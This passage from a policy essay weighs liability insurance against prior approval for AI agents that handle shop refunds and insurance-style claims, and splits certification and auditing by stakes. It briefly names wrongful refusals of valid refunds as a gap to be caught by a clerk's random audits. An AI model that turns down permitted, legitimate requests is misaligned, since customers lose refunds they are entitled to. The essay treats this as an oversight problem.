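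But the insurer has to know that the chance is one in 1,000, and nobody has measured that chance for most agents. Many agents also run on the same few models. If a bad update made the refund agents at 1,000 shops pay every invalid claim up to a $45,000 daily cap, their insurer could owe $45 million in a day. An insurer may exclude that kind of failure, which leaves the worst case uninsured. The incentive is also weaker if the company that writes the safety standard earns a commission while a separate insurer pays the claims.

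Liability is a reasonable substitute for prior approval when the possible loss is moderate, traceable and within someone's ability to pay. It is less suitable when the loss could be severe, because no payment makes up for a death and a court case comes years after the accident.

### Dividing the work at low and high stakes

For $40 refunds, the arguments about knowledge and speed matter most. The developer can test the model and the supplier can test the agent, but the shop should certify its own deployment because its staff know its customers and can cancel a mistake before midnight. An outside evaluation of every shop would cost more than it saved. The main gap in this arrangement is wrongful refusals. A clerk who had no part in buying the agent should check a random sample of them, and a consumer regulator should be able to ask for the results.

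For $2,000 claims, the shop can't collect enough evidence quickly by itself, and the supplier has a larger incentive to exaggerate. The supplier should pool results from many shops, and an auditor it didn't choose should re-mark a sample of them. The shop should then test the agent on whatever is unusual about its own claims. If an insurer agrees to cover the losses at a reasonable price, that is useful further evidence. No government official needs to approve the agent first.

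The Boeing case supports requiring permission from a body the company can't dismiss when an agent's error could kill someone or do more damage than the company could pay for. Developers would still run most of the tests, since they have the data and the experts. But the law should give the approving body the right to see all the evidence, including whatever the developer would prefer to redact from the public version, and the power to withdraw permission after a change. The body also needs enough specialists to understand what it is approving, and the agent should stay under supervision until the body has them.
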